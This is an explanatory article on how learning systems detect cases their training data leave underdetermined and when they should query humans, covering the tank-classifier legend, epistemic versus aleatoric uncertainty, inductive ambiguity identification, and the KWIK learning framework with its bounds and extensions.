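# How learning systems represent what their training data leave open, and when they should ask a human

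## What it means for training data to leave an action open

Machine-learning programs infer rules from examples, but usually several rules fit the same examples and can still give different answers in a new case. An answer that the training data leave open in this way is *underdetermined*. A program that answers anyway is guessing, usually without any outward sign. Researchers study how a program can notice such cases and when it should ask a person. They draw on statistics, learning theory, active learning (the study of programs that choose which examples people should label) and, since the mid-2010s, AI safety.

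### The tank classifier

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives one version of a stock illustration, in which the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They looked through the pictures and found that every Soviet tank was in sunshine and every American tank was under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

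The tank story probably never happened. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected decades of retellings, which contradict one another on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and whether the network relied on cloud, shadow or film development. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1992), but the Dreyfus text is about telling woods with half-hidden tanks from the same woods without them, not American tanks from Soviet ones. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, cites the same text but reverses the weather. Gwern's best guess is that the story began at a talk in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested there that a tank-spotting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

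Gwern would prefer that people stop telling the tank story, partly because modern practice makes this particular mistake unlikely. Engineers now brighten and darken training pictures at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a million varied images. The general problem still occurs, though. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the classes by the bubbles instead of the insects. In ordinary image collections, the loss of accuracy seems smaller, though still serious. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros in which a car classifier built on one collection fell from 57% to 36% accuracy on another. The tank story is still an unusually good thought experiment, because four kinds of picture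 are enough to show the whole problem.

### Rules that the data cannot separate

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps inputs to answers or actions, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of all candidates the learner considers. The two hypotheses that matter here are the type rule, which classifies a picture by the type of tank in it, and the brightness rule, which classifies every bright picture as Soviet.

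| Picture | In the training data? | Type rule | Brightness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank, cloudy | yes | US | US |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | no | Soviet | US |
| US tank, sunny | no | US | Soviet |

A learner commonly scores a hypothesis *h* by its empirical risk, the average penalty over the *N* training examples:

$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

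Here ℓ is the penalty for answering *h*(*x*ᵢ) when the right answer is *y*ᵢ. Both rules score exactly zero. When the data are free of noise, the *version space* is the set of hypotheses that fit every example. It includes both rules and others such as "Soviet only if the tank is Soviet and the day is sunny". With noisy labels even the right rule misses some examples, so a learner keeps a looser set, the *plausible hypotheses*, which only have to fit the data well enough. According to Taylor and colleagues, the usual test is whether a hypothesis gave the training data a sufficiently high likelihood.

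More pictures of the same sort wouldn't distinguish the two rules, and neither would the standard check of testing the classifier on pictures held back from training. Most of the theory behind that check assumes that examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is the same in training and in use. Under that assumption, the brightness rule isn't a mistake, because sunny American tanks never appear and the two rules agree on every picture that does. A perfect score on the held-back pictures then correctly predicts a perfect score in the field.

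The brightness rule can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs met in use and those met in training. If half the days in the field are sunny and the weather has nothing to do with whose tank it is, the rule is wrong half the time. Taylor and colleagues add a worse case, in which deploying the classifier causes the shift because the Soviets hear about it and start disguising their tanks, much as spammers rewrite their messages once they know how the filter works.

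A learner that compares hypotheses can detect this ambiguity only if its hypothesis class includes a suitable rival. *Realizability* is the assumption that the class contains a correct hypothesis. If the class contains only rules about overall brightness, the type rule is missing, so every surviving rule labels a sunny American tank Soviet and the learner finds no ambiguity. Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability distribution over their own parameters, have the same difficulty. Taylor and colleagues imagine one with a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. It would automatically become unsure about sunny American tanks, but someone has to give it that variable first, which they call "quite difficult in practice".

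Researchers don't expect realizability to hold exactly. In a 2016 talk published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment group), Jessica Taylor remarked that the actual universe won't be in the learner's hypothesis class, since hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. A bigger class helps but doesn't remove the problem. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even when the class contains all possible computer programs, any finite amount of data lets a learner choose only among programs up to some length, and describing nature may take a longer one.

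### Two coins

A program can be unsure about something that is not open in this sense. Consider two coins, one known to be fair and the other known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal odds. The right forecast for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads. After one look at the trick coin, the forecast for that coin changes to 0% or 100% and stays there. The forecast for the fair coin stays at 50% however many tosses an observer watches, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

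Uncertainty about the fair coin is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the right hypothesis is known. Uncertainty about the trick coin is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and the right further data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili is as unsure as they would be about a coin toss, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty. Most real cases mix the two kinds. In an example from *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), someone has just been handed a coin and has flipped it a few times. They don't know whether it is biased, and they couldn't predict the next toss with certainty even if they did.

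The difference starts to matter when the program can refuse to answer, wait or gather more information. An even-money bet of $100 on the next toss is worth nothing on average with either coin. If the gambler can watch one toss first, the bet on the trick coin becomes a certain $100 win, while the bet on the fair coin is still worth nothing on average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant for an agent that has to answer immediately.

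One labelled picture of a sunny American tank rules out the brightness rule, which prevents the wrong answer on every later picture of that kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call uncertainty about which hypothesis in the class is best approximation uncertainty. They separate it from model uncertainty, which is also epistemic but concerns whether the class itself is the right one. This is the realizability worry again.

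They also admit that the line between chance and ignorance is less clear than the coins suggest, because it depends on which features the builder uses to describe the inputs. Two classes that a learner cannot separate using one feature may be fully separable when it has a second. If tanks of both kinds were photographed in all weathers, a classifier given only the average brightness of each picture could never do better than chance, and its uncertainty would look aleatoric. Given the whole picture, it could learn to tell the tanks apart. When a program treats some uncertainty as irreducible, that judgment therefore depends on the inputs it receives as well as on its training data.

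### Why a confident classifier gives no warning

It would be convenient if a classifier's own confidence fell whenever the data left the answer open. Nothing in ordinary training makes that happen. Training returns one hypothesis, written *ĥ*, and the confidence attached to answer *y* for a new picture *x* is

$$p(y \mid x, \hat{h})$$

This is the probability of the answer assuming *ĥ* is right, and it doesn't account for other hypotheses that fit the data equally well. So a network that classifies by brightness may give a sunny American tank a 99% chance of being Soviet, while one that classifies by tank type would give it 1%. A learner that kept both hypotheses and weighted them equally would give 50%. The brightness network made no arithmetic error, and its confidence would be justified on pictures like those it was trained on.

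Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that a strong image network misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Amodei and colleagues, some of whom had seen the problem in their own work, report that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their errors. They worry that such errors will escape human review. If a hospital sends doctors only the cases on which the classifier is unsure, the doctors will never see a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence.

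A middling score isn't a much better signal. A forecast of 50% fits both the fair coin and the trick coin, so on its own it doesn't show whether asking would help. A forecast that covers several tosses together distinguishes them, because the chance of two heads in a row is one in four for the fair coin and one in two for the trick coin. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes this point with a lopsided pair of coins.

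### Querying, deferring, abstaining

People use "ask a human" to mean several things, and the differences matter for safety and cost. To *abstain* is to decline to answer, whether or not anyone else answers instead. To *defer* is to hand the current decision to a human. To *query* is to ask a human for an answer and learn from it.

Suppose the tank classifier meets a sunny American tank and responds properly, by abstaining, deferring or querying. If it abstains, the picture goes unlabelled, which may be harmless in an archive but not on a battlefield. If it defers, an analyst labels the picture, but the classifier doesn't change, so the analyst must label the next sunny American tank too. If it queries, the analyst's label eliminates the brightness rule, and the classifier need not ask the same question again. Some of these responses have other names in older literature. Hüllermeier and Waegeman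 mention classification with a reject option, which lets a program refuse to classify, and active learning, in which it acts to reduce its own uncertainty.

Only epistemic uncertainty gives a reason to query, since there is nothing to learn from another toss of a coin known to be fair. Deferring to a human can make sense whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, because the human may have information that the program lacks, or the decision may be one that a person should make.

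### The problem as alignment researchers posed it

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described the problem in 2014 in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. They considered how to teach a very capable system what people value from labelled examples. A builder might label many scenes of happy people good and many scenes of needless suffering bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may well be that human-shaped things displaying happy emotions are good, and a system that acted on it might build cheap animatronic figures that mimic happiness. No training example rules this out, because nobody thought to include such figures and label them worthless. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a system, given its training data and a model of the world, could identify the dimensions that the data neglect. It could then question its operators, ideally about cases that resemble the earlier examples but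 differ along the neglected dimension.

One version of the agenda lists this problem as "ambiguity identification". Taylor and colleagues call it *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they credit to Soares and Fallenstein and the one that stuck in this literature. In more ordinary machine-learning terms, they ask how to train systems to detect when the data leave a new case highly underdetermined and to notify people. Taylor's example in the talk is a cat detector whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. However good the detector is, the data don't determine whether a lion counts as a cat, so where safety matters it should report that the case is ambiguous.

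In the same year, Amodei and colleagues described a closely related problem, which they called robustness to distributional change. A model is trained on one distribution, *p*₀, and then used on another, *p*\*. They want it to perform well often on *p*\*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask for human input. One remedy they review assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. The builder reweights each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that inputs that will be more common in use count for more. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the resulting estimates can be very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close. The tanks are an extreme case because sunny American tanks have probability zero under *p*₀, so there are no examples to reweight and the method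 cannot supply the missing label.

Taylor and colleagues regard the two problems as the same technical challenge. The problems overlap heavily, but an input can be unfamiliar without being underdetermined. A Soviet tank photographed on the brightest day of the year may look unlike anything in the training set, yet both rules still classify it as Soviet. A system that sent every unfamiliar picture to the analyst would waste a lot of the analyst's time on such cases.

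A system that asks for help needs a way to represent what its training data leave open. The most common way is a set of plausible hypotheses that can disagree, and the strictest rule for using one is to answer only when all the hypotheses agree. Taylor and colleagues note that a system could instead keep one joint probability distribution over the answers to all questions, with no hypotheses in it. The builder must also decide which questions are worth a person's time. Soares imagines a learner that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest. Finally, the builder must decide when the system should hand a decision to a person. In their 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues want systems that, after some initial period, make no significant mistakes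 and consult people only when necessary. These goals conflict, because the surest way to make no mistakes is to ask about everything.

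## Answering only when every plausible hypothesis agrees

A useful standard for a learner that can ask questions must limit both its questions and its errors. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed such a standard, usually called KWIK. A KWIK learner may decline to answer, but every answer it gives must be accurate, and the number of times it can decline is capped. The cap is very low for some simple kinds of hypothesis, but for others that look just as simple it is so high that the learner would keep asking for as long as it was in use.

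### The protocol

KWIK describes a game between a learner and an environment. Both start with the hypothesis class *H*, the largest error ε that an answer may have, and the largest acceptable probability δ that the whole run goes wrong. The environment secretly picks a correct hypothesis *h*\* from *H*. The two then repeat four steps.

1. The environment chooses an input *x* and shows it to the learner.
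2. The learner outputs either a prediction *ŷ* or the don't-know answer, written ⊥.
3. A prediction must lie within ε of the correct output *y* = *h*\*(*x*). A single prediction outside that range fails the entire run.
4. After a ⊥, the learner receives an observation of *y*. Without noise the observation is *y* itself. With noise it is *y* plus a random error that averages zero or, when *y* is a probability, the 1 or 0 that results from one trial.

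A run may fail with probability at most δ, and it may contain at most *B*(ε, δ) don't-know answers. Ideally, the bound *B* is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers that describe the size of *H*.

The guarantee must hold even when the environment chooses *h*\* and the inputs adversarially, so it can't rely on the i.i.d. assumption that let the brightness rule pass its tests. A KWIK learner that has seen only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones must still classify a sunny American tank correctly or output ⊥, however rare such tanks are.

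The learner also gets no feedback on its predictions, because it receives observations only after outputting ⊥. This is harmless while every prediction is right, but is a serious weakness when the hypothesis class is wrong.

Li and colleagues built KWIK from two older models. Leslie Valiant's PAC model (1984) requires a learner to be "probably approximately correct", and Nick Littlestone's mistake-bound model (1987) measures performance by the number of mistakes.

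| Model | Inputs | When the learner sees the correct output | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | drawn from one fixed distribution | during an initial training period | inaccurate predictions after training |
| Mistake bound | adversarial | after each mistake | the total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | adversarial | after each ⊥, possibly with noise | the total number of ⊥s, with no inaccurate predictions allowed |

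A mistake-bound learner makes few errors in total, but nothing limits when the last one comes. It may work perfectly for years and then fail on a new kind of input. A KWIK learner would instead output ⊥ on that input to request the answer. KWIK is the most demanding of the three models. A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have output ⊥, and a mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner for the same class. Neither conversion works in reverse for every class.

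### Keeping every hypothesis that still fits

The simplest KWIK learner memorises answers and never generalises. It outputs ⊥ ("I don't know") the first time it receives an input, stores the answer and repeats it whenever that input recurs. If the number of possible inputs, |*X*|, is finite and the observations have no noise, it outputs ⊥ at most |*X*| times.

Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm does generalise. It keeps the version space, which starts as the whole of *H*. For each new input, it computes each surviving hypothesis's answer. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. If any two disagree, it outputs ⊥, receives the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong.

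This algorithm outputs ⊥ ("don't know") at most |*H*| − 1 times. It never deletes the correct hypothesis, because that hypothesis always gives the correct answer. So whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, their shared answer is correct. The algorithm outputs ⊥ only when the remaining hypotheses give at least two different answers. At most one of those answers can be correct, so the algorithm deletes at least one hypothesis after each ⊥. It starts with |*H*| hypotheses and always keeps the correct one, so it can delete at most |*H*| − 1. If the type rule and the brightness rule are the only candidates, it outputs ⊥ at most once.

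Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with *n* regular patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one of them, the instigator, is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. Each night, the learner sees who has come in and has to predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing which patron is the instigator and which is the peacemaker.

With 10 patrons there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorisation may need 1,024 don't-knows. There are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two parts, so enumeration needs at most 89. From the first night, enumeration can answer for an empty bar and for a full one, because all 90 hypotheses predict peace in both cases. If five patrons come in, 25 hypotheses predict a fight, because they put the instigator among the five present and the peacemaker among the five absent. The other 65 predict peace, so the learner outputs ⊥. If a fight then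 breaks out, only the 25 hypotheses that predicted it remain.

The bound of 89 is pessimistic here, because the first ⊥ always deletes at least nine hypotheses, but other classes do reach their bound. Suppose the correct rule is an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1,023, and the learner must decide whether each number it meets is at or below the cut-off. If an adversary presents 1,023, then 1,022, and so on downwards, each number separates only one remaining hypothesis from the rest, so the learner may output ⊥ 1,023 times. A learner that picked its own questions could halve the range each time and finish in ten questions.

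### Working out which costs are known

A system can't list infinitely many hypotheses, but it can still be easy to check whether those that fit the data agree. Li and colleagues show this with a navigation problem. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and tries to take the route with the lowest total cost out of three. Each edge of the map has three known numbers, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of those numbers with a weight vector *w*, which the agent isn't given. The true weights are [1, 2, 0]. The agent observes the cost of each edge it crosses.

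Each route includes four edges with the numbers [1, 1, 1], which cost 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 each, or 12 together. The routes differ in their remaining edges.

| Route | Remaining edges | True cost | Estimate with weights [1, 1, 1] | What follows from one trip along the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | 12 + 2*c*, with *c* unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

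Li and colleagues first give the bottom route's cost as 15 and later as 14. The correct figure is 14, because [0, 1, 1] has a cost of 2 and [0, 0, 0] has a cost of 0.

An agent with no information might sensibly begin with the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It would learn that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Standard regression might then choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations exactly. With those weights, the middle route looks cheapest, so the agent takes it again. It sees the same costs, which give it no reason to change the weights, so it keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers the one that costs 12.

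Instead, a KWIK learner works out which costs the observations determine. Since [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The bottom route therefore costs 14, and the agent can reject it without trying it. No combination of the observed vectors produces [0, 0, 1], so the observations don't constrain its cost. Every weight vector that fits the observations has a first weight of 1 and second and third weights that add up to 2, but the third weight alone could be anything.

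The agent provisionally treats the unknown cost as zero. The top route then appears to cost 12, so the agent takes it on its second trip, finds that [0, 0, 1] does cost zero, and can solve for all three weights. If the edge had cost 5, the trip would have cost 22 and the agent would have returned to the middle route afterwards. If costs can't be negative, treating unknown costs as zero never overestimates a route's cost, so a route that looks cheapest and has no unknown edges must be the cheapest. Taking a route with unknown edges teaches the agent the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of those it has seen, which can happen at most *d* times when each edge carries *d* numbers. The agent therefore takes at most *d* bad routes, here three.

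The learner can often answer before it has identified the correct hypothesis. For example, suppose the input is a location on a flat plain and the output is its distance from a hidden transmitter. After one don't-know, the learner is told the distance, so the transmitter must lie on a circle around that location. A second don't-know gives a second circle, and the two normally cross at two points, either of which could be the transmitter's position. These points are mirror images across the line through the two measured locations, so every location on that line is equally far from both. The learner can therefore answer correctly anywhere on the line and needs a third don't-know only for a location off it. It never needs more than three, even though the transmitter could be at any of infinitely many points.

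### Noise

With noisy observations, one answer no longer rules out a hypothesis. Take a coin whose probability of heads, *p*, is unknown. The learner has to predict *p* to within ε, and each ⊥ gets it one toss. It averages *T* tosses to get an estimate *p̂*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, limits the chance that the estimate is too far off:

$$\Pr(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$$

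Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *T* gives the KWIK bound:

$$B(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), this comes to about 185 tosses. Tightening the accuracy raises the number more than tightening the confidence does. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to 738, while cutting δ to 0.01 raises it only to 265.

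After those 185 tosses the learner never outputs ⊥ about the coin again, because it only has to estimate the coin's probability. This holds even if *p̂* is 0.5 and it can't predict a toss better than chance. A KWIK learner therefore asks questions to reduce epistemic uncertainty and stops when only aleatoric uncertainty is left.

Noise increases the number of don't-knows more in problems with more structure. For linear functions of *d* inputs, like the edge costs above, *d* don't-knows are enough when observations are exact. With additive noise, Li and colleagues report a bound of Õ(*d*³/ε⁴), which they credit to earlier work by Alexander Strehl and Littman. Ignoring logarithmic factors, which the tilde indicates are omitted, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by sixteen. Strehl and Littman's algorithm fits the weights by least squares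 and predicts only when two measures of certainty are both high. One reflects the number of earlier samples and how close they are to the new input, and the other reflects how suitable those samples are for a least-squares estimate. In 2008 Li and colleagues knew of no general method for making a noise-free KWIK learner tolerate noise, and they listed this as an open problem.

### Combining learners

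When a builder doesn't know which hypothesis class is right, Li and colleagues' union algorithm runs a separate KWIK learner for each of *k* classes. If all the active learners predict the same answer, the algorithm outputs it. If any learner outputs ⊥, or if two predictions differ, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and gets the correct answer. It then passes that answer to the learners that output ⊥ and permanently removes any that predicted wrongly.

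Suppose the builder is sure only that the output is either the input's distance from an unknown point on a line or a straight-line function of the input. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The first two inputs are 2 and 8. Both learners output ⊥ on each, and the correct answers are 2 and 4. These answers place the distance learner's unknown point at 4 and give the straight-line learner a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of 4/3. For an input of 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the straight-line learner predicts 5/3, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ again. The correct answer is 3, so the algorithm eliminates the straight-line learner.

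Li and colleagues print the bound for the union algorithm as (1 − *k*) + Σ*B*ᵢ, where *B*ᵢ is the bound for the *i*-th learner. The first term has the wrong sign. The algorithm can output ⊥ because one of its learners did, which happens at most Σ*B*ᵢ times. Otherwise it outputs ⊥ because two predictions differ, and then at least one learner is wrong and goes. The learner for the correct class always stays, so this happens at most *k* − 1 times. Adding the two gives

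$$B(\varepsilon,\delta) = (k-1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i(\varepsilon,\delta)$$

One way to check the formula is to give every class just one hypothesis. Each learner then has a bound of zero, and the union algorithm becomes the enumeration algorithm with *k* hypotheses, whose bound is *k* − 1. The corrected formula gives this bound, whereas the printed one gives a negative number of don't-knows. In the worked example, the corrected bound is 5, but the algorithm returned only 3 don't-knows because both learners returned "don't know" on the same two inputs.

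When observations are noisy, the algorithm can't dismiss a learner for one bad prediction. Li and colleagues' version for two learners treats predictions within ε of each other as agreement and outputs their midpoint. Each learner has to be accurate to within ε/4, which keeps the midpoint's error to at most 3ε/4. When the predictions are further apart, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and adds each learner's squared error to its running total. After enough disagreements (about 3,276 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), it drops the learner with the larger total. That is a lot of questions to ask a human expert just to choose between two learners, but it is the worst case, in which their predictions differ by only slightly more than ε.

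### Exploration in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues designed KWIK mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The agent's inputs depend on its earlier choices, so the PAC model, which assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution, fits badly. Several efficient algorithms already handled this by separating what they had learned accurately from what they hadn't. With KWIK, Li and colleagues tried to state exactly what such algorithms need from their learning component.

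Rmax, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, is the simplest of them. It treats the world as a set of states with a few actions available in each, and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In KWIK terms, each of these probabilities is a separate coin. With *n* states and *m* actions there are *n*²*m* coins, and if each gets an equal share of the failure probability δ, the total bound is on the order of (*n*²*m*/ε²) ln(*nm*/δ). A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 coins. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each needs 485 observations, or 194,000 in all. Each move counts as an observation for all ten possible next states, so 19,400 moves can supply them.

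Rmax treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so the agent is drawn to try it. The agent therefore either behaves nearly optimally or learns something, and the number of steps on which its policy falls well short of the best is polynomial. Li and colleagues describe a more elaborate version that stacks components in four levels. A noisy union algorithm at the top learns which features of the world influence which others, and coin learners at the bottom estimate the probabilities.

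In these algorithms, a ⊥ leads the agent to try the unknown action and observe the result rather than ask a person first. KWIK allows either, since it specifies only that an observation follows a ⊥. Whether trying the action is acceptable depends on whether the agent can recover from the worst result, and the guarantee for Rmax doesn't account for that.

The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* describes a version that can ask a human. A learner consults 100 experts, each of which gives a probability. If all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of their predictions. Otherwise it abstains by outputting ⊥, gets the human's answer, and uses it to reward or penalise the experts. Experts that make enough bad predictions gradually lose influence.

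### The price of never guessing

A KWIK learner can meet its guarantee with a manageable number of questions only for some classes of rules. Li and colleagues' example of a class that takes too many is conjunctions, which are rules that give "true" only when every condition on some list holds. If the conditions come from *n* yes-or-no features, a mistake-bound learner can guess "false" whenever it is unsure and make at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to say "don't know" on the order of 2^(*n*/2) times to collect the negative examples that identify the rule. With 40 features, the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may ask roughly a million questions.

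The reason is easier to see in a still simpler class, which Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010). Each rule in this class is positive on exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs with n binary features. A learner that is willing to guess answers "negative" every time until it is wrong, and that one mistake reveals the whole rule. A KWIK learner has to output ⊥ on each new input until the positive one turns up, because any input it hasn't seen might be positive. This can take 2ⁿ − 1 don't-knows, or 1,048,575 with 20 features.

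The guessing learner avoids a million questions and makes only one mistake, but that mistake always falls on the positive case. If the inputs are combinations of drugs and the positive one is the fatal combination, the guessing learner makes no mistakes until it approves that combination. The KWIK learner needs its million questions to rule this out when the hypothesis class gives no information about which combination is fatal. To reduce the number of questions, the builder would need a narrower class, in which the answers for some combinations carry information about others.

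It isn't obvious which classes a system can learn while rarely saying "I don't know". Li and colleagues noted that other learning models have a "dimension", a single number that measures how hard a class is to learn, and that nobody had found one for KWIK, so they listed learnable classes one by one. According to *reliable prediction*, it is hard to show that a class is KWIK-learnable if it is more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The rules that a modern neural network can represent are far more complicated than either.

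### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner with a finite class of hypotheses can ask far fewer questions if it may be wrong a few times. When one mistake is allowed, their basic method counts how many surviving hypotheses give each answer to a yes-or-no question. If fewer than √|*H*| are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

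Before its first mistake, each ⊥ deletes at least √|*H*| hypotheses, whichever side turns out to be right, so there can be at most √|*H*| of them. A mistake means that the minority was right, which leaves fewer than √|*H*| survivors. The learner can then switch to ordinary enumeration and finish with fewer than √|*H*| further don't-knows. The total is below 2√|*H*|, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about √(2|*H*|). For *k* mistakes, the general bound is

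$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

For a million hypotheses the guaranteed maximum falls as follows, with the adjusted threshold used for one mistake.

| Mistakes allowed | Don't-knows needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle, in which someone with a supply of identical eggs wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, they have to start at the bottom and try every floor in turn, which corresponds to enumeration. Each mistake the learner is allowed corresponds to one extra egg. With two eggs, they can skip several floors at a time until the first egg breaks and then use the second to check the floors they skipped, which takes about 14 drops for 100 floors.

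The reduction depends on a change to the protocol. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, whereas in Li and colleagues' model it sees the answer only after outputting ⊥. The change makes no difference to enumeration when no mistakes are allowed, because an answer that every remaining hypothesis predicted rules none of them out. But a learner that is allowed mistakes needs to find out when it has made one. In practice, somebody has to notice and report each wrong answer, and a hospital may not learn of a missed diagnosis for years.

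The method also has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are exponentially many, so Sayedi and colleagues give faster algorithms for particular classes. One of them learns disjunctions, rules that are positive when at least one item from an unknown list is present. For example, a patient reacts to a meal if it contains any of several unknown allergens. The algorithm sorts foods into known allergens, known safe foods and undecided ones. It can answer with certainty if the meal contains a known allergen or consists only of safe foods. If the meal contains exactly one undecided food and no known allergen, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and then learns from the patient's response whether that food is an allergen. If there are two or more undecided foods and no known allergen, it predicts a reaction, and if the patient doesn't react, it learns that all of them are safe.

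Each mistake therefore settles at least two foods, and each ⊥ settles one. With *n* foods, the algorithm makes at most *n*/2 mistakes, and if it makes *M* mistakes, it answers ⊥ at most *n* − 2*M* times. For 20 foods, the limit is 10 mistakes, where the standard mistake-bound guarantee is 20. Every mistake is a false alarm, because the algorithm guesses only that a meal will cause a reaction, so it never tells the patient that a dangerous meal is safe. Whether mistakes are false alarms or missed reactions may matter more than how many there are, and a bound on the total doesn't capture this difference. A second algorithm lowers the limit to *n*/3 mistakes in exchange for more ⊥ answers. *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2014) later gave polynomial-time algorithms whose trade-off between mistakes and ⊥ answers is close to the best possible.

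For rules that separate two classes with a straight boundary, the version space contains infinitely many weight vectors. Sayedi and colleagues estimate how these divide between the two answers by randomly sampling weight vectors that fit the data so far. If nearly all of the sample gives the same answer, the learner outputs it, and if a substantial minority gives the other answer, the learner outputs ⊥. This method drops the requirement of unanimity, but it works without a list of the hypotheses.

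### When no hypothesis is correct

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the correct rule is in *H*. When it isn't, Li and colleagues' definition still limits the number of don't-knows, but the predictions "need not be accurate". So a KWIK learner with the wrong class can make any number of wrong predictions and must still stop asking once it reaches the limit.

The bar example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that two of the 10 patrons, Ann and Bob, are instigators and Carol is the peacemaker, but every hypothesis in the class has just one instigator. On the first night Ann is there alone. Nine hypotheses predict a fight and 81 predict peace, so the learner outputs ⊥. A fight breaks out, which leaves only the nine hypotheses in which Ann is the instigator. On the second night Ann and Carol are there together. The learner outputs ⊥ again, and there is no fight,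 which leaves one hypothesis: Ann starts fights and Carol stops them. On the third night Bob is there alone, and the learner predicts peace, but a fight breaks out.

Because the learner gave a prediction, it doesn't see the result. It will make the same error whenever Bob is there without Ann or Carol, and it will never output ⊥ again. To an operator who watches only how often it asks, it appears to have mastered the problem after two questions.

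The enumeration algorithm checks whether any hypothesis survives, because if none does, the correct rule can't have been in *H*. On yes-or-no questions, this check can never detect a wrong class under Li and colleagues' protocol. The learner sees the answer only when it outputs ⊥, which it does only when the surviving hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them always matches the answer. To detect a wrong class, the learner also needs feedback on its predictions. If it had seen the result of the third night, it would have deleted its last hypothesis and discovered that the class was wrong. A builder can provide some of this feedback by having people check a sample of the confident answers, though the KWIK bound doesn't count these checks.

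Li and colleagues left the unrealizable case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it with a definition that lets the learner's best model of the environment have some error. They proved that an efficient learner in this weaker sense produces an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the connection that motivated KWIK still holds. But they also found that learning can become substantially slower without the realizability assumption, even in simple problems.

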